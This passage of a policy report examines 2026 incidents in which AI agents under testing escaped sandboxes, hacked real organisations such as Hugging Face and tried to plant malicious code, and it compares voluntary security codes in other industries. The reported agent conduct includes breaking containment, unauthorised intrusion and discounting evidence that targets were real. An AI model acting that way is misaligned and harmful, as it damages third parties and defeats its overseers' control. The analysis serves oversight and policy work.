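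Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that three dismissed workers believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI disputes this and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but the dispute could make other employees more cautious about raising concerns.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

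Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found them by reviewing transcripts of what its models had done.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access, which Anthropic had not intended, to a misconfiguration in a test environment supplied by another firm. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, so they had some reason to think that their targets were not real. But Anthropic concluded in September that the models had discounted evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the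 models to hide what they had done.

That September assessment also disclosed a fourth case. Anthropic's first search had covered 141,000 transcripts and missed it, Infosecurity Magazine reported. That search included only tests in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, an approach that risks missing failures nobody expected. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases.

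Outsiders know less about the incidents involving the other two companies, Meta and Google, so it is harder to judge which safeguards failed or whether the hacked companies suffered much harm. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

### The British test

AISI's incident was different because the institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to find out whether people could misuse them for cyber attacks. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems.

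The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, which could have harmed anyone who used the software. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

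AISI accepted part of the blame. According to Cyber Daily, it had set up some tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and it thought this had pushed the models towards more extreme methods. It had also not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it had not realised that models with safety training needed to be told.

OpenAI found a similar problem. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Testers can reduce this risk by removing broken tasks and giving models a way to stop, but some tests need very hard problems, and perhaps nobody knows in advance which of them are impossible.

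Clearer instructions may not be enough either. In a follow-up published in October, AISI replayed the attack on the open-source project. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although, when asked separately, it often described such an attack as harmful. Testers therefore need barriers that work even when instructions do not change a model's behaviour.

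### Which promises applied

The UK Code is a useful test of what a careful developer should have done, although nobody can sign it. Of the four companies, only Meta had not signed the EU Code.

| Practice | Where it appears | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 2023 White House commitments, UK Code | The incidents occurred during such tests |
| Separate environments | UK Code; EU Code, to stop models copying themselves | OpenAI's agents escaped; Anthropic's environment had a faulty setting; AISI allowed internet access |
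| Limited permissions | UK Code | OpenAI gave many agents the same login to the software service |
| Incident plans | UK Code | OpenAI investigated two alerts but let testing continue or resume |
| Incident reporting | EU Code, to the AI Office | OpenAI and Anthropic went public; it is unclear what they told the Office |

The codes did not address the central danger. The UK Code calls for separate development environments mainly to protect data and live systems from intruders. The EU Code's sandbox rule covers models copying their own weights, whereas the agents at Hugging Face were looking for test answers. It is also debatable whether the EU Code applies to a research model that a company never intends to put on the market.

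The codes also offer little guidance on what models learn to do in training. During one training run, OpenAI's agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their tools didn't work, and some were rewarded for it. The UK Code's provisions on training data would not have caught this, because no attacker had tampered with anything.

Other failures involved practices that the codes covered but people did not carry out properly. Anthropic intended to keep its tests offline, and a check of the supplier's environment should have shown that they weren't. The UK Code requires organisations to assess the risks of outside components, so the rule was adequate, although Anthropic had not promised to follow it. OpenAI's shared login is a less clear example. Agents needed access to install software, but giving so many of them the same credentials made it easier for them to exchange messages and harder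 to keep them apart.

OpenAI had the monitoring tools and on-call staff that a baseline code calls for, but its staff did not connect the early alerts or stop the tests for long enough. No code would have specified exactly when the on-call team should stop them. OpenAI has since written its own rule for the most severe alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

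The sandbox is the best example of an OpenAI safeguard that was not enough. The company had tested it, but the agents combined several zero-days, which a baseline code can't require anyone to fix. Such a code could require more independent layers of defence, as RAND's higher security levels do and as OpenAI now recommends.

These explanations overlap, especially at OpenAI. The agents could not have reached Hugging Face as they did without the unknown flaws, but OpenAI could have ended the tests before the agents found a way through, so the missed warnings are the more serious failure. For AISI, the most important explanation is the gap in the codes, which have no rule on when a tester may connect an unrestrained model to the internet. AISI is part of DSIT, the department that wrote the UK Code, so ignorance of the Code does not explain the gap.

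### How soon the public found out

The organisations that disclosed these incidents were often quick once they understood them, but they took much longer to notice them.

| Incident | Who detected it first | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three cases | Anthropic, in a later review | 30 July |
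| AISI's test | AISI's security team, on 28 July | 4 August |
| Anthropic's fourth case | Anthropic, in a wider review | 9 September |
| Meta's case | Unclear | August |
| Google's cases | Unclear | September |

According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, two days after they broke in, and later told the police and the public about the break-in without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer concerned about the safety of its own data. It did not detect the activity that led it to discover its models' involvement until 19 July. It made the connection the next day, told Hugging Face, and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

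OpenAI deserves credit for going public within a day, but it would probably have struggled to keep its role secret. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and OpenAI's name had come up in Hugging Face's investigation. By then, about eight weeks had passed since an OpenAI team first saw agents on the internet without permission.

OpenAI's first disclosure was also incomplete. By the end of July, the company had acknowledged that its agents had affected more organisations than it first reported (ThaiCERT, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, 2026). *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's brief update with the 23-page report from the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August.

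OpenAI eventually published a detailed timeline that included its own mistakes, and it let METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, investigate independently. It also paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic gave METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Under the EU Code, companies send incident reports to the AI Office, so outsiders learned far more from these public accounts than they would have from reports made under the Code.

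OpenAI's disclosure also seems to have prompted others to look for cases of their own. Anthropic mentioned it when announcing its own cases and encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. This is a success for voluntary disclosure, but it depended on Hugging Face noticing the break-in. Otherwise, several of these cases might still be undiscovered in old transcripts.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

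On 29 September, a New York non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), the group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission, but is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

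LASST brings the case under California's unfair competition law and relies on the state's law against hacking. It also cites a state law that bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm on its own. The complaint lists other incidents that came to light after July, including a May attack on the public software library RubyGems and attacks on Australian government websites. LASST argues that without a court order, OpenAI's agents will probably break out again.

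OpenAI may not have to answer that argument if it can show that LASST has no right to sue. Hugging Face is not part of the case, and LASST says the incident harmed it by forcing it to divert staff and money to deal with it. CNBC reported that the case appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, so there is little precedent. State officials may get further than LASST. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents.

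LASST sued OpenAI on the day six companies signed the Joint Commitment. LASST wants a court order that would require much the same as the commitment's promise on hacking, but a judge could punish OpenAI for disobeying the order.

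## What became of earlier voluntary codes in other industries

The record of voluntary codes in other industries suggests that companies follow them mainly when outsiders can check compliance and penalize failures. Britain made its code for connected devices law after most manufacturers failed to meet one of its simplest guidelines. Members of an American chemical industry code with no real penalties cut their pollution no faster than other companies. Nuclear operators, who faced inspectors, an insurer and a regulator, improved a great deal.

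### The British code for connected devices

In October 2018, the British government published a voluntary code for makers of consumer devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras, door locks and baby monitors. Many devices left the factory with the same password on every unit, so anyone who knew it could take over thousands of them. The first three of the code's 13 guidelines were to stop using such passwords, give security researchers a way to report flaws, and keep the software updated. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. ETSI later did the same with the UK Code for AI.

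The government began planning a law before the standard was finished. In May 2019 it consulted on making some of the guidelines mandatory, saying that it had encouraged a voluntary approach but still saw serious shortcomings in many products. It had waited only seven months, less time than many companies need to design a new device, but slow uptake in the following years supported its decision.

The best evidence comes from Copper Horse, a security consultancy that has checked every year since 2018 whether makers of popular devices tell researchers how to report a flaw. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, give the figures for all eight years:

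| Year | Manufacturers with a way to report flaws | What happened that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Government publishes the code |
| 2019 | 13.3% | Government consults on a law |
| 2020 | 18.9% | ETSI publishes EN 303 645 |
| 2021 | 21.6% | Government introduces a bill |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Parliament passes the Act |
| 2023 | 24.0% | Copper Horse greatly enlarges its sample |
| 2024 | 35.6% | The Act takes effect in April |
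| 2025 | 40.5% | First full year under the Act |

IoT Australia's *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security* (2020) reported that the IoT Security Foundation, the industry body that published the survey, was dismayed at the 2019 result.

As SecurityWeek's *New UK Framework Pressures Vendors on SBOMs, Patching and Default MFA* explains, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 bans the sale of smart devices with universal default passwords or without a proper way to report flaws. Manufacturers must also state how long a device will get security updates. The rest of the code is still voluntary. A manufacturer that meets the matching provisions of EN 303 645 counts as complying, so the standard was useful even though few companies had adopted it voluntarily.

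It is hard to tell how much the law achieved. The figure rose most, by nearly 12 percentage points, in the year the law took effect. But in 2022 the same researchers had projected that it would be just under 40% in 2025, almost exactly what they later found. Manufacturers already knew in 2022 that a law was coming, so the projection doesn't show what would have happened without one. The sample is also global and includes companies that may sell nothing in Britain.

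The law appears to have had more effect on a narrower measure. The Act requires manufacturers to say when people who report a flaw can expect a response. The share of manufacturers that had a policy and gave such timings more than doubled in 2024 and reached 28% in 2025. Some of the new policies mention the Act.

Copper Horse also checks the manufacturers of devices popular in particular shops. In 2025, 86% of those in British shops had a policy, compared with about 78% in American and European shops. All the manufacturers checked at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had one. But the American figure had risen from 45% in 2024, a much larger increase than in Britain, without a comparable law. Changes in the sample may explain some of that rise, and so may the British Act, since a manufacturer can use one policy for every country. Six of the 15 manufacturers checked on Amazon's British site still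 had no policy, so the law needs enforcing too.

Of 48 makers of devices for businesses, 44 had a policy, although the Act covers only consumer products. These companies may simply be larger and better run. But business customers can also ask about security before signing a contract, which few consumers do when they buy a device. Many buyers of AI systems are businesses, so this is mildly encouraging for the UK Code if they ask about security too.

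### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public did not distinguish much between chemical companies, so a disaster at one hurt them all. The Chemical Manufacturers Association made the programme a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

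The codes required companies to reduce waste but did not say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but in its first decade it expelled none for this.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members to test whether the programme worked. Their data covered 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. American law required these facilities to report how much of each toxic chemical they released.

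A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox gave each chemical a weight based on the size of spill that companies had to report to the authorities:

weight = 1 ÷ reportable quantity in pounds

A chemical with a limit of one pound, such as arsenic, therefore got a weight of 1, and isopropyl alcohol, with a limit of 5,000 pounds, got 0.0002. King and Lenox added up each facility's weighted releases and estimated what a facility of that size in that branch of the industry would normally release that year. The difference between the actual and expected figures showed whether the facility was cleaner or dirtier than its peers. They then tracked how these differences changed from year to year.

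The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in the same branch of the industry. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members. In one statistical model they improved significantly more slowly. In another, which allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was not significant. However, this second model could detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period. The study gives little reason to think the programme made its members cleaner, and only weak evidence that it made them worse.

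The industry as a whole cut its toxic releases by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully have reported great progress under Responsible Care. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme was probably not the cause. The study of the 2023 White House commitments lacks such a comparison.

King and Lenox looked only at toxic releases, so members may have done better on accidents or worker safety. Members may also have reported their releases more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox suggest the programme might even have helped by turning public attention to companies outside it.

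Some researchers blame the poor results of some voluntary codes on a lack of penalties. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses the same problem in economists' terms. One danger is adverse selection, in which the worst companies join because they have the most to gain from a good name. Another is moral hazard, in which companies make less effort after joining because membership protects them from criticism.

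The industry later made the programme stricter. It replied to the research by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme had "third-party verification" (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, later praised the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing as remarkable. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King said that a federal report credited the study with a direct role in improving the programme. This is evidence that the rules improved, but it doesn't show that plants became cleaner. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they can't show whether outside certification reduced pollution.

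### Inspections by other nuclear operators

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. INPO staff and experts from other power companies inspect each American reactor about every two years. They grade the plant and give their criticisms to its owner's chief executive in person.

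Membership of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is voluntary in theory, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier AI, notes that a company must be a member before it can buy cover from the nuclear industry's mutual insurer. A plant's INPO grade also affects what it pays for insurance, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay their start-up until they had fixed particular safety problems.

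INPO could also turn to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox mention two occasions when INPO gave the Commission its own assessment of a plant, one of which ended in a shutdown order. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by leaking damaging information to the Commission.

The industry's results improved greatly. In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible power over a year and shut down automatically about seven times. By 2010 it produced about 91% and usually had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' routine exposure to radiation had also fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

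INPO's chief executive presented these figures, and nobody can compare members with non-members because every American operator belongs. The regulator also demanded more after Three Mile Island, operators gained decades of experience, and companies had a commercial reason to keep their reactors running. INPO probably deserves a good deal of the credit, but the evidence is weaker than King and Lenox's evidence against Responsible Care.

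INPO did not prevent every serious failure either. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel. SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* reports that the Commission's inspectors had prepared an emergency order the previous autumn to close the plant for inspection, but senior officials held off, partly to avoid hurting the plant's finances. When the regulator behind a voluntary scheme hesitates to act, serious faults can go undetected for longer.

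Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. Ellis, its former chief, lists several advantages it had in a 2015 talk, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*. The operators had just been through the same crisis, competed less because they sold power in different regions, used almost identical technology, and had few trade secrets to hide from each other. They also had a financial stake in each other's safety, because American law requires all the other operators to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The blogger Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why they acted so fast.

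The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that the oil industry create a body similar to the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). But World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the commission saw difficulties, because only 26 companies owned American reactors, on 66 sites, while the oil industry had many more companies, more varied technology and more secrets. The commission's co-chair, William Reilly, stressed that INPO worked alongside government regulation and was not a substitute for it.

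### The Secure by Design pledge

The newest precedent is the closest to AI in its technology. On 8 May 2024, 68 software companies signed a pledge from the American cyber agency, CISA, to make their products safer. The pledge has seven goals, including wider use of multi-factor login, fewer default passwords and a published policy for reporting flaws. Each company had a year from signing to demonstrate "measurable progress", but could choose how to do so and which products to start with. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA originally wanted firmer commitments but that industry executives pushed back.

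Far more companies signed CISA's secure-by-design pledge than reported progress on it. After six months it had 248 signatories, and Jack Cable, who helped to run it, told The Record that "maybe 15 or so", or about 6%, had published reports showing concrete progress. The signatories still had at least half a year left, and Cable said in the interview, *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, that the results had exceeded expectations. CISA did not plan to remove companies that failed to report, because it wanted the public to notice that they hadn't.

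By June 2025 the first 68 companies had reached their deadline, but CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* linked to reports from only ten companies. The page was probably incomplete. It omitted Okta and Sophos, for example, although both had described their progress to The Record. CISA warned readers that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence to the pledge". It had planned for a civil society organisation to review companies' progress independently, but no such review seems to have appeared.

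Some of the reported changes are real improvements. Snowflake, a data storage company, announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025. In 2024, criminals had used such logins to steal data from many of its customers, so it had a strong reason to act anyway. Nobody seems to have compared signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, as King and Lenox did for chemicals.

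The pledge kept gaining signatories after most of the people who created it had left CISA. Cable left at the end of the Biden administration, and the other two senior advisers, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced their departures in April 2025. Lord and Zabierek have since founded their own software safety organisation, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* listed 267 names in September 2025, and *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a blog post by Bright Defense, a company that sells security reviews, put the total at 367 in July 2026. In *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, Geller (2026) described the agency in October 2026 as still recovering from major cuts to its workforce.

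CISA's review of 2024 and 2025 found that 41.5% of the entries in its catalogue of exploited flaws belong to types that have been among the most common nearly every year since 2019. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, concludes that too many vendors have moved too slowly. The 41.5% includes flaws from companies that never signed the pledge, and many of the flaws are older than the pledge, so the figure doesn't prove that the pledge failed.

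### How far the lessons carry over to AI

| Code | Who checked | What a company risked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected devices, before the Act | Outside researchers, for one guideline | Bad publicity | Slow uptake, then a law |
| Responsible Care, before certification | The company | Expulsion, which never happened | Members improved no faster than others |
| INPO | Experts from INPO and other operators | Higher insurance costs, loss of cover, action by the regulator | Large improvements, partly for other reasons |
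| Secure by Design | Nobody | Bad publicity | Few public reports in the first year |

The codes differed most clearly in what a company stood to lose by not complying. The Tuck School's account of King's work says that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO, called the nuclear regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The closest equivalent for AI is the EU's AI Office, which has the power to fine developers. It could come to play the same role, but it hasn't yet shown that it will act. Elsewhere, developers can often change their promises freely. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, no outside body could demand a justification.

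Penalties for breaking a voluntary code are of little use if nobody can tell who broke it. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made factories report their emissions, and they argued that penalties should come from "informed outsiders". AI developers don't have to publish similar data on how they protect model weights. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares four ways of governing AI models in use, rates self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest. Some of the technical checks it considers mean little unless a trusted outsider vouches for them.

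The small number of frontier developers should make inspection easier. INPO had 26 members, while only six companies signed the Joint Commitment, so a small team of inspectors could visit each signatory several times a year. But these companies are rivals with valuable secrets, and none would welcome a competitor's engineers into the building that holds its model weights. An inspection body could avoid this problem by using only its own staff. It could also inspect only security, since an inspector can check who has access to a file without learning how the company trained the model.

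AI developers also lack the nuclear operators' stake in each other's safety. If thieves steal one laboratory's model, the others may suffer from bad publicity or new laws, but they don't have to pay for the damage. They might even gain customers. A shared insurance scheme could give them that stake, though its members would first have to agree on how much the theft of a model could cost.

The British approach to devices looks slow compared with AI development. The device law took effect five and a half years after the device code. At that pace, a law based on the UK Code would take effect in mid-2030, after many generations of models. Even INPO's two-year cycle would be too long for a laboratory that replaces its best model every few months. But some good rules stay useful for years. The device law concentrated on a few simple duties that don't depend on how a device works, and a ban on keeping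 model weights on personal laptops would be just as easy to apply to next year's models.

The hardest difference to overcome may be who suffers when something goes wrong. A nuclear operator that has a meltdown loses a reactor worth billions, so it has a strong interest in safety even if it cares little about the neighbours. King and Lenox suggest that pollution mattered to chemical companies mainly through their reputation, which they could also protect with good public relations. The theft of model weights is closer to the chemical case, because the developer still has its model and may be able to keep selling it, while the thief could use the copy to attack people anywhere.

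## Whether voluntary codes are enough where the risks are high

Voluntary codes may be enough for an ordinary business, which suffers much of the harm when its security fails. They are not enough for frontier developers, because most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on others and one careless company can put everyone at risk. Operators of critical infrastructure also need binding duties, though a voluntary standard can supply much of the detail of those duties.

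### Speed, expertise and reach

Companies can adopt a code in weeks, while a law usually takes years. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five lawmakers who had sponsored the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California called on laboratories to negotiate a shared framework for slowing AI development, because the technology would probably advance faster than governments could act. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the framework and did not see it as a replacement for legislation.

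A company can improve its security quickly too. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January, partly to better protect its weights. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted the delay, and no law appears to have required it. But companies can drop voluntary measures just as quickly, as several did with their pledges to pause.

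Supporters of voluntary codes also point out that companies understand their own systems best. According to Duball, Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. This is a good reason for governments to consult companies, but not to let companies judge their own work. OpenAI and Anthropic both let METR investigate their 2026 incidents, so outsiders can evidently do some of the judging.

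The British government makes a more careful case. In *Minister Lloyd speech on software security and cyber resilience*, Liz Lloyd (2026), the minister for the digital economy, presented voluntary codes as a better choice than either new regulation or doing nothing. The speech was about software security, but the UK Code for AI follows the same approach. Lloyd's example was the World Health Organization's code on hand hygiene, which no law enforces. Lloyd said it had helped to reduce infections greatly since 2009. Hospitals are a favourable case, however, because washing hands is cheap and a hospital that neglects it sees its own patients fall ill. AI developers may have less reason to protect model weights, since doing so is expensive and the victims of a theft could be strangers in another country.

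Codes can also work across borders more easily than laws. Wang and colleagues accept that a voluntary measure lets a company use one approach in countries with very different legal systems. This matters most for China. In January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the American and Chinese governments had agreed on little about regulating powerful AI, although leading scientists from China and the West had signed joint statements. The two governments have since moved towards a hotline for reporting incidents, but they are far from a shared law.

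Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, but none published the framework it had promised, so the pledge had less reach in practice than its list of signatories suggests. Laws can also affect developers abroad, as the EU's AI Act does by applying to any developer that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based.

### Learning before legislating

A government that legislates too early may fix the wrong rules. Duball writes that House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI. Voluntary codes let companies try different methods first. Wang and colleagues add that companies may then aim for something better than minimizing their legal risk.

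In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, a Cato Institute article, Frazier (2026) would limit new forms of governance to clear market failures and to cases where uncertainty about the rules holds back important development. This is a sensible test for most uses of AI. A shop that buys a poor chatbot can replace it without the government's help. The theft of a frontier model is different, because the people harmed by it may never have dealt with the developer.

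The argument for learning first also depends on somebody recording the results. Outsiders found evidence for only about half of what companies had promised the White House in 2023, and almost none of the companies had published anything about insider threats. Lawmakers learn little from a trial period if they can't see which methods companies tried or whether those methods worked.

### Who pays when a model is stolen

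Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center complained that the American people bear the costs of developers' unsafe decisions. A sum with made-up numbers, which could be in millions of dollars a year, shows why this weakens a voluntary code.

Suppose that a protection for model weights costs a developer 10 and prevents expected losses of 30. The developer would bear only 4 of those losses, and other people would bear the remaining 26. Society as a whole gains 20 from the protection, but the developer sees a different picture:

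| What the developer takes into account | Benefit to the developer | Cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own losses | 4 | 10 | No |
| Also a better reputation, worth 3 | 7 | 10 | No |
| Also a government procurement rule, worth 5 | 12 | 10 | Yes |

The procurement rule could require anyone selling AI to the government to have the protection. The developer would then gain 2 by installing it, even without a law covering all developers. This supports the British idea of using customers to spread good practice.

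This calculation assumes that the developer gains the 3 and the 5 only if it installs the protection. If nobody checks, it could sign the code, skip the work and gain the full 8 instead of the 2 it would gain by installing the protection.

Suppose an inspector might catch a developer that pretends, and that the developer would then lose the whole 8. The developer expects to gain 8 × (1 − chance of being caught) from pretending, so it does better by being honest only if the chance of being caught is above 75%, which few inspectors can achieve. If a regulator also imposed a fine of 16, a chance of just over 25% would be enough. Penalties can therefore make up for imperfect inspections, but a purely voluntary code has no fines.

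Other changes could also make the protection worthwhile for the developer. If courts made the developer pay for at least 10 of the 30 in losses, a procurement rule would be unnecessary. If better tools cut the cost of protection from 10 to 6, reputation alone would be enough to justify it. Some developers will also pay for protection because they care about the public, a motive this calculation leaves out.

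The real figures are unknown. A developer may bear more than 4 in 30 of the losses, since a theft could ruin the company's standing with investors or let a rival undercut its prices. But the harm to outsiders could also be far greater than 26 if the thief used the model to attack hospitals or power grids.

### When one company stays out

Competition makes it harder for a developer to adopt protections that mainly help others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors are "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". A laboratory that slows its researchers with strict access rules, for example, may fall behind a competitor without them.

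Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that this race is real but thinks a good example can counteract it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this effect a "Race to the Top". When recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why. After a few did so, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice.

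This is plausible, because laboratories compete hard for a small number of researchers. But the evidence comes from an executive whose company benefits from the story, and recruits probably learn more about a company's published research than about its security. Amodei also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

In a passage that Stanton quotes, Amodei warns that a single company that departs from safe practices could endanger everyone, even if most others follow them, so he does not rely on good examples alone. A second illustrative calculation shows how much one company can matter.

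Suppose that six developers follow a security code, and that each has a 2% chance of losing its model weights to a thief in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 multiplied by itself six times, so the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − 0.98^6 ≈ 11%

If one developer stays out and faces a 20% chance instead, the result is:

1 − (0.98^5 × 0.80) ≈ 28%

The same method gives the results of some other changes:

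| Situation | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| All six follow the code | 11% |
| Five follow it and one stays out | 28% |
| The five halve their own risk to 1%, and the sixth stays at 20% | 24% |
| The five stay at 2%, and the sixth halves its risk to 10% | 19% |
| Nobody follows the code, and all six face 20% | 74% |

Halving the outsider's risk lowers the chance of a theft more than halving the risk at all five other companies. A code that attracts only careful developers therefore reduces risk where there is least to gain. But the last row shows that a code could be very valuable even if one company stays out. If five companies really cut their risk from 20% to 2%, the chance of a theft would fall from 74% to 28%.

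These results hold only if following the code causes the lower risk. If the five would have protected their weights anyway, the code has achieved nothing. Researchers reached roughly that conclusion about the chemical industry's early code when they compared its members with non-members.

The sum is also correct only if the thefts are independent. If all six developers relied on the same cloud company, one flaw could expose several of them at once. The chance of at least one theft in a year would then be lower than the table shows, but a year with any thefts would tend to have many more of them. Attackers may also change targets. A thief who would accept any leading model will try the least protected developer first, which would push that developer's risk above 20%.

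Finally, the sum treats every theft as equally harmful. A company's absence from the code matters less if its model is much weaker than the others, and more if its model is the best, because the code then doesn't cover the model whose theft could do the most harm.

### Vague promises and missing penalties

Wang and colleagues warn that a company can sign a voluntary commitment and then carry it out only partly, or in a way that nobody can verify. The pledge may even do harm by making the public think the company has acted. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) similarly argues that without outside assurance, the minimum level of safety rests on "developer-made promises". The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the Joint Commitment will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

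Drafters could fix some of these problems without a law. They could replace "proportionate" protection with a list of named measures and require every signatory to report on each one. But precise promises carry more legal risk, so fewer companies will sign them. A law can be precise without covering fewer companies, because they can't opt out.

Laws can be vague as well. The EU's AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cyber security for the strongest models, which is no clearer than "proportionate". The law's advantage is that a regulator or court can eventually settle what the word means, in a decision that binds the company.

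Some measures also work only if everyone adopts them. Wang and colleagues think voluntary commitments are less likely to change markets and supply chains. The water company, for example, would like a month's notice before its supplier replaces the model behind the engineers' assistant. Software vendors could build their testing around such notice if most model companies gave it, but if only one did, they would still have to prepare for sudden changes from the others.

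### American state laws

New York, California and Illinois have made some of these promises legal duties. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the main terms of the New York and California laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits that Illinois will require.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
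| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year |

The duty to publish a framework closely resembles the promise companies made in Seoul. A signatory that ignored the Seoul promise risked only criticism, but in California a large developer that publishes no framework now breaks the law. The Illinois audits resemble the outside assessments in the Joint Commitment, except that companies will not be able to withdraw from the audits.

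This approach is close to what *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". The report did not support or oppose any particular bill, but the phrase suits SB 53 well because the law still lets each company choose its own safety measures.

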